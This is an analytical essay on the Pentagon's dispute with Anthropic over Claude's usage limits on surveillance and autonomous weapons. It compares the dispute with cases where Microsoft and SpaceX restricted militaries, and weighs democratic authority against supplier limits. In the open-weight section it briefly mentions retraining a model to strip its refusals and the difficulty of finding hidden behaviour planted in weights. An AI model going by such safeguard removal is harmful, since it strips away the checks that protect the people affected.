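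If the Pentagon can switch a task to another model within a day, a single company gains little by threatening to leave. But the department has to test and approve every model and each new version, and train staff to recognise each model's mistakes. A backup is of little use in an emergency if nobody has tested it on the task.

Having several suppliers also does not help much if they all refuse the same thing. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they compete for many of the same researchers, some of whom object to military work. This is a smaller problem for the Pentagon now because the replacement companies have accepted versions of the all-lawful-uses clause. It could grow again if public opinion or a serious accident made several companies reconsider at the same time.

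### Making models replaceable

The state-owned software layer that Wei and Shu propose would let a military change models without rebuilding everything else. They also want a reduced operating mode for when no suitable model is available. They argue that a system that stops when its model is withdrawn may be safe, but is a weakness in a war. Allies could use different models as long as they agreed on how their systems record data, apply limits and request human approval.

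Military staff already used AI models through Maven rather than directly, but replacing Claude in it was still difficult. Palantir operates Maven, so the Pentagon's ability to change models also depends on a contractor. If the state owned the software, it would need engineers to maintain it and would have to keep up with commercial products that change every few months.

Requiring every model to produce results in the same format makes it easier to switch models, but the format may leave out whatever a better model does differently. A military that wants the full benefit of one model will probably build some of its work around that model, which will then be harder to replace.

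### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that such a model gives a government more control than a closed one, because the government holds the weights and no supplier can take them away.

Part of this advantage already existed with Claude, which Anthropic could not withdraw from classified systems. The larger gain is that the military could retrain an open-weight model itself, removing refusals without invoking the Defense Production Act or forcing a company's engineers to do the work. A licence might still restrict military use, but the developer would have little chance of discovering a breach.

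Grogan also claims that open models have caught up with commercial ones for most tasks. The evidence includes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning. That comparison is old for this field, and it does not show how an open model would perform on targeting data or classified reports. Open models also would not help an agency that wanted Mythos for an ability they could not match.

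Grogan adds that most of the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came from China. The Pentagon could run one on an isolated network, but the developer could have hidden unwanted behaviour in the weights. Such behaviour is hard to find even with access to the weights, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. American companies have also released open models, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the Pentagon would still depend on those companies to publish better ones.

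The military would also take on work that a supplier normally does. It would need its own computers, specialists to adapt the model, and people to test each change for new errors. Removing a refusal may make a model more likely to attempt a task without improving its performance, in which case Amodei's objection about reliability would still apply.

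## How other governments have met limits set by suppliers

Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Microsoft and SpaceX have more control over how customers use their services, because they run the data centres and satellites that provide them. During wars, Microsoft has restricted the Israeli military's use of its technology, and SpaceX has restricted the Ukrainian military's. These cases mostly concern cloud storage and satellite internet, not language models, but the companies' objections were similar to Anthropic's. Microsoft objected to mass surveillance, and SpaceX objected to the use of its service to control drones.

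### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. The ministry buys them on Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The ban covers civilians of any nationality, whereas Anthropic's surveillance restriction covers only Americans.

In May 2025, after complaints from its employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply.

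On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A later Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a Dutch data centre. Intelligence officers could play back and analyse the calls of an entire population.

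Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the investigators never opened the ministry's files, because the company promises its customers privacy. They relied on Microsoft's business records, which showed that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft ran the servers but learned of the suspected breach from journalists. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access.

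On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It also gave officials a chance to show that their use complied with its terms. The Guardian's sources said Microsoft had told Israel that the unit had broken those terms. Publicly, the company said only that it had evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's report. It could not have established much more without reading the files.

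Microsoft's decision seems to have had little effect on the surveillance. Unit 8200 apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) quotes unnamed Israeli officials who told local media that the unit had backed up its data and suffered no operational damage. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but the early transfer makes their claim plausible.

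Israel's military did not respond to journalists on the record at the time, and there is no report of the government suing Microsoft or banning it from other work. The two sides continued to do most of their business together. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, published in May 2026, reports that Microsoft had not extended the block to the rest of the military or the ministry.

Israel already had a different arrangement with Amazon and Google, two of Microsoft's competitors. Under Project Nimbus, they provide the government with cloud services from data centres in Israel. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from restricting Israel's use of these services, even if that use breaks their standard terms. If the report is accurate, Israel had obtained something like an all-lawful-uses clause years before Hegseth demanded one from American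 suppliers.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. A Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had asked Elon Musk for it on Twitter, and Musk replied within ten hours that it was active. Ukrainian troops soon used it to talk to their commanders, stream drone video and aim artillery.

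A year later the company described this as a misuse of its service. *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (Roulette, 2023) quotes SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, as saying that the agreement with Ukraine was for humanitarian purposes, such as connecting hospitals and banks. She accepted military communications but said that controlling drones went beyond the agreement. SpaceX had taken steps to limit drone control, but she would not describe them. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check her reading of it. She also said that she had not thought about offensive use when the company sent terminals into a war zone, which suggests that SpaceX worked out at least part of its position afterwards.

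The most serious known restriction on Starlink in Ukraine came in late September 2022. According to Reuters (2025), Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake, including parts of the Kherson region, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Three people familiar with the order believed Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. A few months before the report, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing."

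SpaceX had an internal map showing which areas had coverage, but the map did not show what soldiers were doing with the connection. Shotwell referred to reports of drone use, and a former White House staffer told Reuters that Musk had asked American officials where and how Ukraine was using Starlink. The company could therefore block service in an area much more precisely than it could block a particular use. Blocking an area would have disconnected any field hospital there along with the drone operators.

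A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for the failure to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. Surveillance drones lost their video links, and artillery units had trouble hitting targets. One specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours and another remembered it lasting several days, which may mean that its length varied along the front. The outage delayed the offensive, but Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

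In the same month, Musk refused a request to provide coverage around Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. His biographer at first reported that he had switched off existing coverage there, then conceded that this was wrong. The difference matters when judging a supplier, because a sudden shutdown can strand soldiers who have planned around a service, while a refusal to extend it takes away nothing they already had.

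Ukraine had few ways to respond. Officials phoned the Pentagon during the outage and got little explanation. Fortune (2023) reported that after Shotwell's remarks, a presidential aide, Mykhailo Podolyak, publicly demanded that SpaceX side with either Ukraine's freedom or Russia's "right" to kill and seize territory. Fedorov was more conciliatory and said all the terminals were working. Kyiv could not easily threaten to stop paying, since SpaceX, Poland and the United States were covering much of the cost.

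In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract with SpaceX for Starlink coverage in Ukraine. A research firm valued the contract at $537 million. Ukraine later fitted Starlink antennas to sea drones and bomber drones. It is unclear whether SpaceX had dropped its objection to offensive use or was tolerating such use.

### From Musk's limits to Washington's

By early 2026 Ukraine was itself asking SpaceX for restrictions, because Russian forces had begun attaching Starlink terminals to drones that struck deep inside the country. Within a week, SpaceX had set terminals in Ukraine to disconnect above about 72 km/h, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek newspaper's version of a Ukrainian report. SpaceX and Kyiv also set up a register of authorised terminals. Infobae's *Ucrania señala que Rusia se enfrenta a dificultades en el frente* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian defence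 adviser's claim that Russian command had "collapsed" as a result. He was not a neutral source, but the episode shows that a supplier's technical limits can also help its military customer.

The next restriction hurt Ukraine. On 14 October 2026, fast-moving drones began to lose their connections through Starshield, the version of Starlink that SpaceX built for military and government customers. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος quotes a soldier whose unit first blamed the weather, because it had no warning and ordinary Starlink terminals still worked. Some units cancelled missions and lost drones worth millions of dollars in total.

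Accounts of the speed limit differ. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a limit of 160 km/h that fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. A Ukrainian defence ministry source said on 15 October that terminals worked at up to 160 km/h. According to the Greek report, the limits ended after a week.

SpaceX may have had no say in the decision to limit Starshield for Ukraine. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters, in a story The Straits Times republished as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, that the White House had sent the Pentagon a message to slow the service. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior official denied that Trump had made any such request, and the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's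 *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military or the president.

Musk had an interest in avoiding blame, but the three officials' account supports him. If they are right, the Pentagon's involvement did not make Ukraine's connection secure, because it gave the American government a way to restrict the service for its own political reasons, in addition to whatever control SpaceX kept.

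### What European and British law would allow

Constantin claims that the American dispute "could not take the same shape" in Europe. The argument is that the EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, so a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, with "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to".

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that also sells to civilians must follow the Act in that part of its business, but the Act gives the developer no right to impose limits on an army.

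However, no American AI law gave Anthropic that right either, and the Pentagon used procurement law against it. Whether the same could happen in Europe depends on European procurement law, which gives governments more power than Constantin's argument suggests.

The main EU law on defence purchases is Directive 2009/81/EC. Under it, a defence ministry could require bidders to allow all lawful uses of their products and reject any bid that did not accept this condition, without deciding whether the supplier was a security risk. It could also exclude a supplier on several grounds, including grave professional misconduct, such as breaking a promise about security of supply under an earlier contract. Another ground is that the ministry finds the supplier too unreliable to rule out risks to the state's security.

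Under the directive's reliability ground, a ministry can exclude a supplier even if there is no adversary or bad motive, and it can rely on secret evidence to do so. According to the preamble, a product's features can create the risk. A government could therefore argue that a model trained to refuse certain tasks is unreliable, much as the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned about Claude. No European court appears to have ruled on this argument. The supplier would probably reply that exclusion was disproportionate if the ministry could just reject its bid.

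The supplier could take its case to a national court or review body. Except in some urgent cases, the ministry must wait at least ten days between announcing its choice and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object first. A judge can suspend the process, cancel an unlawful decision or award damages. But the directive does not cover contracts for intelligence activities, and Article 346 of the EU's main treaty lets governments depart from the rules to protect essential security interests connected with arms. The EU's Court of Justice interprets that exception narrowly, and it is doubtful that a general-purpose model would fall within a category meant for weapons.

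British law comes closer to the American designations. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public buyer may exclude a supplier that it determines to be a threat to national security. The Act does not define such a threat. A minister can also put a company on a central debarment list and specify the contracts from which buyers must exclude it.

A buyer must give the company a reasonable opportunity to respond before excluding it, and a minister must investigate before adding it to the list. The company then has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the listing and 30 days to appeal. It can appeal only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law, so an appeal that simply disputes the minister's assessment of the risk would be hard to win.

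Constantin is therefore right about the AI Act but wrong, at least for the United Kingdom, to conclude that there could be no designation to challenge. A British minister could not lawfully copy everything the Trump administration did. Debarment concerns public contracts, so it would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its unrelated business. A supplier that suspected retaliation for its public statements could invoke Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' expression as well as individuals'. It is uncertain how a court would apply Article 10 to a refused contract term.

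### China's duties to assist the state

Chinese companies have explicit legal duties to help the government. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. On paper, these laws leave a Chinese AI company little room to refuse. But the text of the laws does not show how often officials use these powers, or whether companies negotiate what they provide.

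A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the AI developer DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. Reuters could not independently verify the claims, and the official worked for a rival government. Even if the claims are true, they do not necessarily show that China forced DeepSeek to do anything, since an army can buy a company's products or download its free models without coercion.

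The Chinese developer DeepSeek prohibited military use in the licence for its V3 model of December 2024. Its R1 model appeared a month later under a standard open-source licence without that ban. It is not known why DeepSeek changed the terms, or whether it ever tried to enforce the earlier ones against the Chinese military.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back.

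### When the supplier is foreign

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act because the company and most of its staff are in the United States. Israel has no comparable power over a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, and Ukraine has none over satellites that SpaceX operates from California. A government without such power can pay more, complain publicly, pressure the supplier's local branch or find a replacement.

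The local branch can also become a problem for the supplier. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left suddenly, and Ynet linked his departure to doubts about whether the branch had reported honestly to headquarters on its defence work. According to The Decoder (2026), the Guardian reported that investigators had also considered whether Israeli employees had divided loyalties. Microsoft now plans to review how it handles security clearances outside the United States. An employee whose clearance forbids discussing a project may be the only person at the company who knows that a customer is breaking the company's terms.

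A foreign supplier may also be subject to other countries' laws. Ynet reports that Microsoft feared lawsuits and fines in Europe over the Palestinian recordings. This gave the company a commercial reason to enforce its own terms, which it might not have had if Unit 8200 had stored the calls in Israel.

Suppliers do not always treat foreign and domestic customers alike. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) points out that while SpaceX was objecting to Ukraine's offensive use of Starlink, the US Army was using it in experiments to fire on targets faster. There may have been good reasons for the difference, such as contract terms or the risk of escalation with Russia. But a foreign military cannot assume that a supplier will apply its stated principle equally to its own government.

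The supplier's home government can also cut off service. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight when the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The developers had no dispute with Anthropic, and a promise from the company to keep the service running would not have helped them.

Foreign suppliers may have fewer rights when a government excludes them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kolin* (2024) that companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU cannot demand equal treatment under EU procurement rules. The United States has such an agreement, but it leaves out much defence purchasing. An American developer might therefore find it harder than a French competitor such as Mistral to challenge exclusion from a European defence contract.

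Several governments are looking for suppliers they can control more easily. Taiwan is developing its own satellite network, and Canada is backing one from a domestic company, Telesat, with a CA$2.3 billion contract, according to Krištopaitytė (2026) in *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, describe a similar search among Ukraine's allies.

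A domestic supplier can still threaten to withdraw. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk said he would decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, and NASA's lawyers had to consider whether this counted as notice to end the contract. He soon retracted the threat. SpaceX had about $22 billion in US government contracts, and Trump had threatened to cancel government work with Musk's companies. Ukraine had no comparable leverage over him in 2022.

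## Should a company's limits bind an elected government?

If Reuters' account of the 2022 Starlink outage is right, one executive limited what an elected government could do while defending its own territory. The Pentagon's supporters see a similar danger in Anthropic's two restrictions. They argue that a company selling AI to the military should have no say in how the military uses it. A person can agree with that and still think Hegseth's penalties were unfair.

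### The case for government authority

The argument has four premises:

1. People who answer to voters and to the law should decide how a country uses force.
2. Company executives do not answer to voters, so they should not be able to overrule officials who do.
3. Commanders need tools that will do what they expect during an operation.
4. If every supplier set its own limits, the military would have to work under a patchwork of private rules.

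The conclusion is that the military should be free to use any AI it buys for every lawful purpose.

Trump appealed to his elected authority in his February post. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, likewise said that control of operations belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes his post.

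The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, has argued the case at more length. O'Neill (2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer, writes in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that control of operations "can't rest with a private permission structure". Her colleague Thayer (2026) contrasts officials accountable to the American people with "profit-seeking corporations" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

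Thayer also argues for predictability. He thinks a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates a risk for commanders even if it does not intend sabotage. Michael and the D.C. Circuit majority had similar worries.

The argument that private rules would become a patchwork is harder to attribute. It appears in neither of AFPI's statements, but it is a natural concern for a department that, as Michael told reporters, wants several companies' models available at once.

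### Refusing to sell and selling with conditions

A government's authority over the use of force does not give it a right to any particular product. If voters elect a president who wants Claude in armed drones, Anthropic can still decide to sell only to hospitals. Thayer accepts this, writing that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business".

Former senior national security officials made the same point to the D.C. Circuit in April. In their brief, they argued that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may buy a different product (quoted in Society for the Rule of Law, *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War*, 2026). Nearly 150 retired judges wrote in another brief that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic" (Gold, *Former judges side with Anthropic*, 2026).

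AFPI's objection is to selling with conditions. Thayer writes that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill argues that once a company's product is closely tied to national security work, the government may treat any conditions on its use as a supply chain concern.

A sale with limits on use can be worse for a military than no sale. If Anthropic had stayed out of defence, the Pentagon would have built its systems around something else. Instead, staff came to rely on Claude, which took months to replace. A commander who runs into a supplier's limit during a war cannot easily switch to another product.

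But Anthropic's restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement. When an accountable official agrees to a limit in exchange for a useful product, the government is using its authority, not losing it. AFPI could object that the official who signed could not foresee a war with Iran, and that later officials inherited the deal. The same is true of most government contracts, though, and the Pentagon can normally end a contract when its needs change.

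This reply depends on the government having another supplier. A company that is the only supplier, as Anthropic apparently was on classified systems in February 2026, can influence policy by refusing the government's terms. Once the department had signed up other companies, Anthropic's restrictions constrained the military much less.

AFPI's position would also affect which companies work with the military. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, asked CNN whether a business could still contract with the government while keeping its own ethical guidelines. If it cannot, the Pentagon will buy from companies that have no such guidelines or that will drop them on request, and it may lose the companies that worry most about how their models fail.

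### Presidents, Congress and gaps in the law

An "all lawful uses" clause holds the government to elected legislators' rules only where Congress has made them. Elsewhere, the clause leaves the decision to the executive branch, which can rewrite its own policies without a vote.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes a possible example, Hegseth's January AI memorandum, which appears to remove the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The memorandum's effect is uncertain because the requirement comes from a separate document, Directive 3000.09, but Hegseth would not need Congress's permission to drop the requirement.

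The government's supporters can reasonably reply that voters who dislike how the president uses AI can replace him or his party, but cannot vote out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If Congress has not set limits, someone still has to decide what they should be, and it is hard to see why that should be a company.

However, voters can judge only what they know about. The military keeps many of its uses of AI secret, and Senator Warren says even Congress has seen little of the military's agreements with suppliers. An election every four years is a weak check on a programme that neither voters nor most legislators have heard of. Anthropic's restrictions did not fix this, since the company could not see what Pentagon staff asked Claude to do.

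Amodei's complaint that the law has not kept up with AI is another reply to the government. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump White House on AI, explaining the problem. The government could already buy people's location data but lacked the staff to go through it all. AI provides what he calls an "infinitely scalable work force".

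If Ball is right, a shortage of analysts protected Americans' privacy where the law did not, and AI has removed that protection without a vote in Congress. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) similarly describes US privacy laws as "lagging decades behind" the government's ability to exploit data.

But calling a law out of date is itself a political judgement. Some Americans might want the government to search purchased data for terrorists, and some legislators may have left the gap deliberately. Toomey, who praises Anthropic for speaking out, says Congress must act too. A supplier that refuses to help in the meantime does not decide the matter for the country, because the government can use another model. Any delay this causes may still be useful, because Congress can change the law next year but cannot easily make an agency forget what it has learned about millions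 of people.

### What the developer knows

Predictability can be a reason for limits as well as against them. A commander who knows in advance that a model is unsuitable for a task can plan around that. Without a limit, the commander may find out only when the model makes a mistake.

Anthropic has some basis for judging where Claude is likely to fail. Lin's order treats as undisputed that language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend or repeat mistaken judgements in their training data, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Anthropic's usage policy excludes applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". If that is accurate, deleting the exclusion from a contract would let the Pentagon use Claude for those applications without making Claude any better at them.

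The Pentagon knows things that Anthropic doesn't, including the enemy's tactics and what will happen if nobody uses the model. A system that wrongly identifies one target in fifty might be intolerable in a city but acceptable for a ship under attack by a hundred drones, if the crew cannot respond fast enough without it. Anthropic can estimate the error rate, but it has no special expertise in deciding whether the ship should take the risk.

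The developer's knowledge clearly supports a duty to warn the customer. It supports a ban less clearly, because a customer who understands the warning might reasonably go ahead. But civilians near a target are also at risk, and they have no vote in American elections and no part in the contract. A supplier may reasonably refuse to help put them in danger, even if an informed commander is willing to.

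### Many suppliers with different rules

The Pentagon already accepts some differences in its suppliers' terms, such as who controls a model's filters, so it evidently thinks it can manage them.

Eight suppliers with long lists of forbidden uses would be harder to manage, especially if their terms were vague. An analyst might have to decide whether the same search counted as "mass" surveillance under one contract and as "unconstrained monitoring" under another. The problem gets worse when a system passes a task between several models, because the whole task may have to follow the strictest supplier's terms.

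This is a good argument for giving every supplier the same terms, but it does not show that those terms should permit all lawful uses. A standard contract with two clearly defined exclusions would be just as uniform, and staff could easily remember the exclusions.

### The comparison with weapons makers

It may seem odd for an AI developer to claim a say in how the military uses its model, since a missile maker doesn't choose the military's targets. The comparison is partly fair, because building something dangerous does not make a company an authority on when to use it.

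But a missile is built for a particular job, while Anthropic trained Claude as a general-purpose model and sold it to customers with thousands of uses, so it is much less clear what Claude is fit for. Missile makers also tell the military about limits such as maximum range, and nobody calls this a veto. A warning that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous warfare is somewhat similar, except that engineers can measure a missile's range, while the company and the military may disagree about how reliable Claude needs to be.

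A model also contributes to military decisions. When Claude ranks targets, its training affects which ones an officer looks at first. Anthropic would have this influence even without a usage policy, so removing the two restrictions would end its formal say over how the military uses Claude, but not all of its influence on those decisions.

The biggest difference is that an AI developer keeps changing its product. A missile in storage stays the same unless the military has it modified, but an AI developer may release several new models during a contract, and each can be better at some tasks and worse at others. A limit that made sense for one version may be unnecessary for the next. Since the developer keeps learning how its models fail, it has a better reason than a missile maker to stay involved after the sale.

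That continuing role also makes the government's worry more reasonable, because the more a supplier can change its product, the more control a military will want over the supplier. On classified networks, the Pentagon decided when to install each new version of Claude. This made Claude more like a missile there than in its commercial form, and weakened Anthropic's case for staying involved.

Grogan argues that governments have eventually taken control of every technology that changed the balance of power between states. Even if he is right about the past, this is a prediction about who will control AI, and it does not settle whether a supplier is wrong to set limits before that happens.

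Drug companies may be a closer comparison to AI companies than weapons makers are. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the distribution of some of its drugs to stop American states from using them in executions, which were legal in those states. Pfizer sold a general product to a large civilian market and objected to one government use. The states kept their authority to carry out executions but had to find other drugs or methods.

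### Limits based on reliability

The strength of the democratic objection to a limit depends on the company's reason for setting it. The company may believe its product cannot do a task safely, want to restate what the law already requires, or think the task is wrong.

The objection is weakest against a limit based on reliability, because a government's electoral mandate has no bearing on how accurate a model is. The company is offering technical information that the government can check. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare is mostly of this kind, since Amodei objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably.

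The company should then be able to describe the evidence that would change its mind. Fourteen Catholic scholars who supported Anthropic in court suggest a comparison with Waymo, the self-driving car company, which they say expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). If an AI company set a similar standard for weapons, the Pentagon could test for itself whether they met it, and much of the dispute would become a question of measurement. If the company kept answering "not yet" without any standard, officials could fairly suspect it of presenting a moral objection as a technical one.

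Anthropic might be wrong about how reliable Claude is, and an overly cautious limit could lead to deaths if the alternative to using Claude is a slower defence. This is a reason to review the limit with each new model.

### Limits that restate the law

A company that forbids only illegal uses does not overrule voters, because it asks the government to follow rules that legislatures and treaties have already set. Most of OpenAI's February terms prohibited uses that were already illegal.

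In a column for the legal site Verdict, the law professor Michael Dorf argues that the two uses Anthropic restricts may already be illegal, mass surveillance under the Fourth Amendment and autonomous weapons under customary international law. He thinks Anthropic still had sound reasons to want explicit exclusions in its contract. Such a clause gives the supplier its own grounds to object or withdraw, which could be useful in secret programmes, where the people whose rights are at stake may never find out and so cannot sue.

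Dorf also infers that the administration refused the exclusions because it plans to do both of the things they would prohibit. The evidence for this is thin, since Hegseth objected to suppliers having any veto and would probably have refused even without such plans.

The government has one serious objection to a limit of this kind, which is that someone has to interpret the law. Dorf's view of purchased data and autonomous weapons is contestable, and Pentagon lawyers read the law differently. If Anthropic could withdraw whenever its own lawyers thought a use was illegal, it could act before any judge had ruled, and it might be wrong. A contract could reduce this problem by sending disagreements to a court or to a security-cleared arbitrator while the military kept using the model for everything else.

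### Limits based on a company's moral judgement

Besides its technical and legal reasons, Anthropic told Lin that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values" and undermine the purpose for which its founders set it up. The democratic objection is strongest against this last reason, because executives have no better claim than other citizens to decide what is right. Publishing the company's values does not change that. Abiri points out that transparency is different from legitimacy, and that writing down principles does not make a company accountable to the people those principles affect.

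The Catholic scholars' brief makes a purely moral case for the two restrictions. The scholars oppose autonomous weapons in principle and say they would even if the weapons were perfectly reliable. Under the Catholic doctrine of just war, a person must judge whether each use of force is proportionate and spares non-combatants. The scholars regard these judgments as matters of practical wisdom that pattern matching cannot replace. Joseph Vukov, one of the brief's main authors, told Crux that such weapons also make it hard to know whom to blame for a bad decision.

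The Pentagon could answer that a commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target has made the necessary judgement. Whether that is enough depends on how much can change between launch and attack. The commander has judged nearly everything that matters when sending a weapon against warships in open sea, but not when sending one into a town for several hours.

The scholars accept that privacy is not an absolute right, but they argue that mass surveillance treats people and their relationships as sources of data. They also rely on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should handle a matter. Mass surveillance moves power from families, towns and local police to a distant central authority. Subsidiarity could also be used against Anthropic, since a company in San Francisco is also far from most of the people its decisions affect.

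The scholars argued that a legal use of a tool is not always appropriate, and that a supplier's limits can show "caution, not defiance". Their argument does not oblige a secular government to accept Catholic teaching, and they did not ask the court to impose it. Brian Green, another main author, noted that the Church and Anthropic might disagree later because the company has not permanently ruled out autonomous weapons.

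A company with a moral objection can fairly claim the freedom not to take part. Former officials defended this freedom in their April brief, arguing that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's "conscientious beliefs" about dangerous uses of its model. That freedom is different from a right to decide what the government does. If the Pentagon can get another model, the work can go on without Anthropic. But if Claude is the only model that can do the work, Anthropic may decide national policy by refusing, and the objection to unelected executives becomes much stronger.

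Other critics think Anthropic's moral judgement is too permissive. The Center for Constitutional Rights and three other groups filed a brief claiming that Claude was already helping the Pentagon commit war crimes in Iran. Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law, one of the four, said the company's "meager restrictions" still allow mass civilian deaths and mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States. Her complaint is partly about who gets protection. A company that protects Americans from surveillance but not their foreign neighbours has made a moral choice for people who had no say in it.

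The restriction on surveillance rests on all three reasons. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more than a user intended, which is a problem of reliability. Dorf thinks the law may already forbid the practice. But Amodei mainly argued that mass surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal, which is a moral and political judgement. On the usual reasoning, that should make the restriction harder to defend than the one on autonomous warfare.

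AFPI's case is about the "terms of war" and "warfighting decisions", which do not ordinarily include domestic surveillance of millions of Americans. The case also depends on officials being accountable to voters. A government that can track where its critics sleep and whom they meet can more easily intimidate the people who are supposed to hold it to account. Officials therefore have a weaker claim to unlimited discretion over surveillance of their own voters than over the choice of a missile.

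### Self-interest and changes of mind

Even people who support Anthropic's restrictions may doubt that a company will keep them. Abiri argues that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. His example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after its chief executive had called advertising a last resort. Google dropped its pledge against weapons work, and Anthropic gave up most of its military usage policy during the talks with the Pentagon. Anthropic could drop the remaining two restrictions under a new chief executive or after a bad financial year.

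The restrictions may also have suited Anthropic's interests. A reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, and public use of Claude grew during the dispute. But Anthropic lost government work and risked losing far more. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the commercial cost as significant and leaves open whether gains elsewhere will make up for it. The company could not have been sure in February that refusing would be profitable, so self-interest alone explains its decision poorly.

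A mixed motive doesn't make a limit wrong. Carmakers fit better brakes partly to sell cars, and the brakes still work. Motive matters more for predicting how long a limit will last. If Anthropic keeps its restriction on surveillance because customers approve, it may drop the restriction when they lose interest.

The Pentagon worries that a supplier might add limits as easily as it drops them. A contract can address this by fixing the terms for its whole length. It protects the public less than it protects the Pentagon, because the company and the Pentagon can agree to remove a limit without telling anyone.

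Abiri concludes that the use of AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He wants legislatures, treaties and the public to decide. As evidence that companies do not simply reflect public opinion, he cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. The result overlapped with the company's own principles by only about half. But the experiment concerned a general chatbot, so it doesn't show what Americans think about either restriction.

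Abiri's argument also weakens the Pentagon's position. Hegseth demanded access for all lawful uses in a departmental memorandum. No legislature voted on it, and his successor can withdraw it as easily as Anthropic can change its usage policy. If Anthropic's warnings about frontier models are accurate, they are a reason for stronger public control over both the company and the department.

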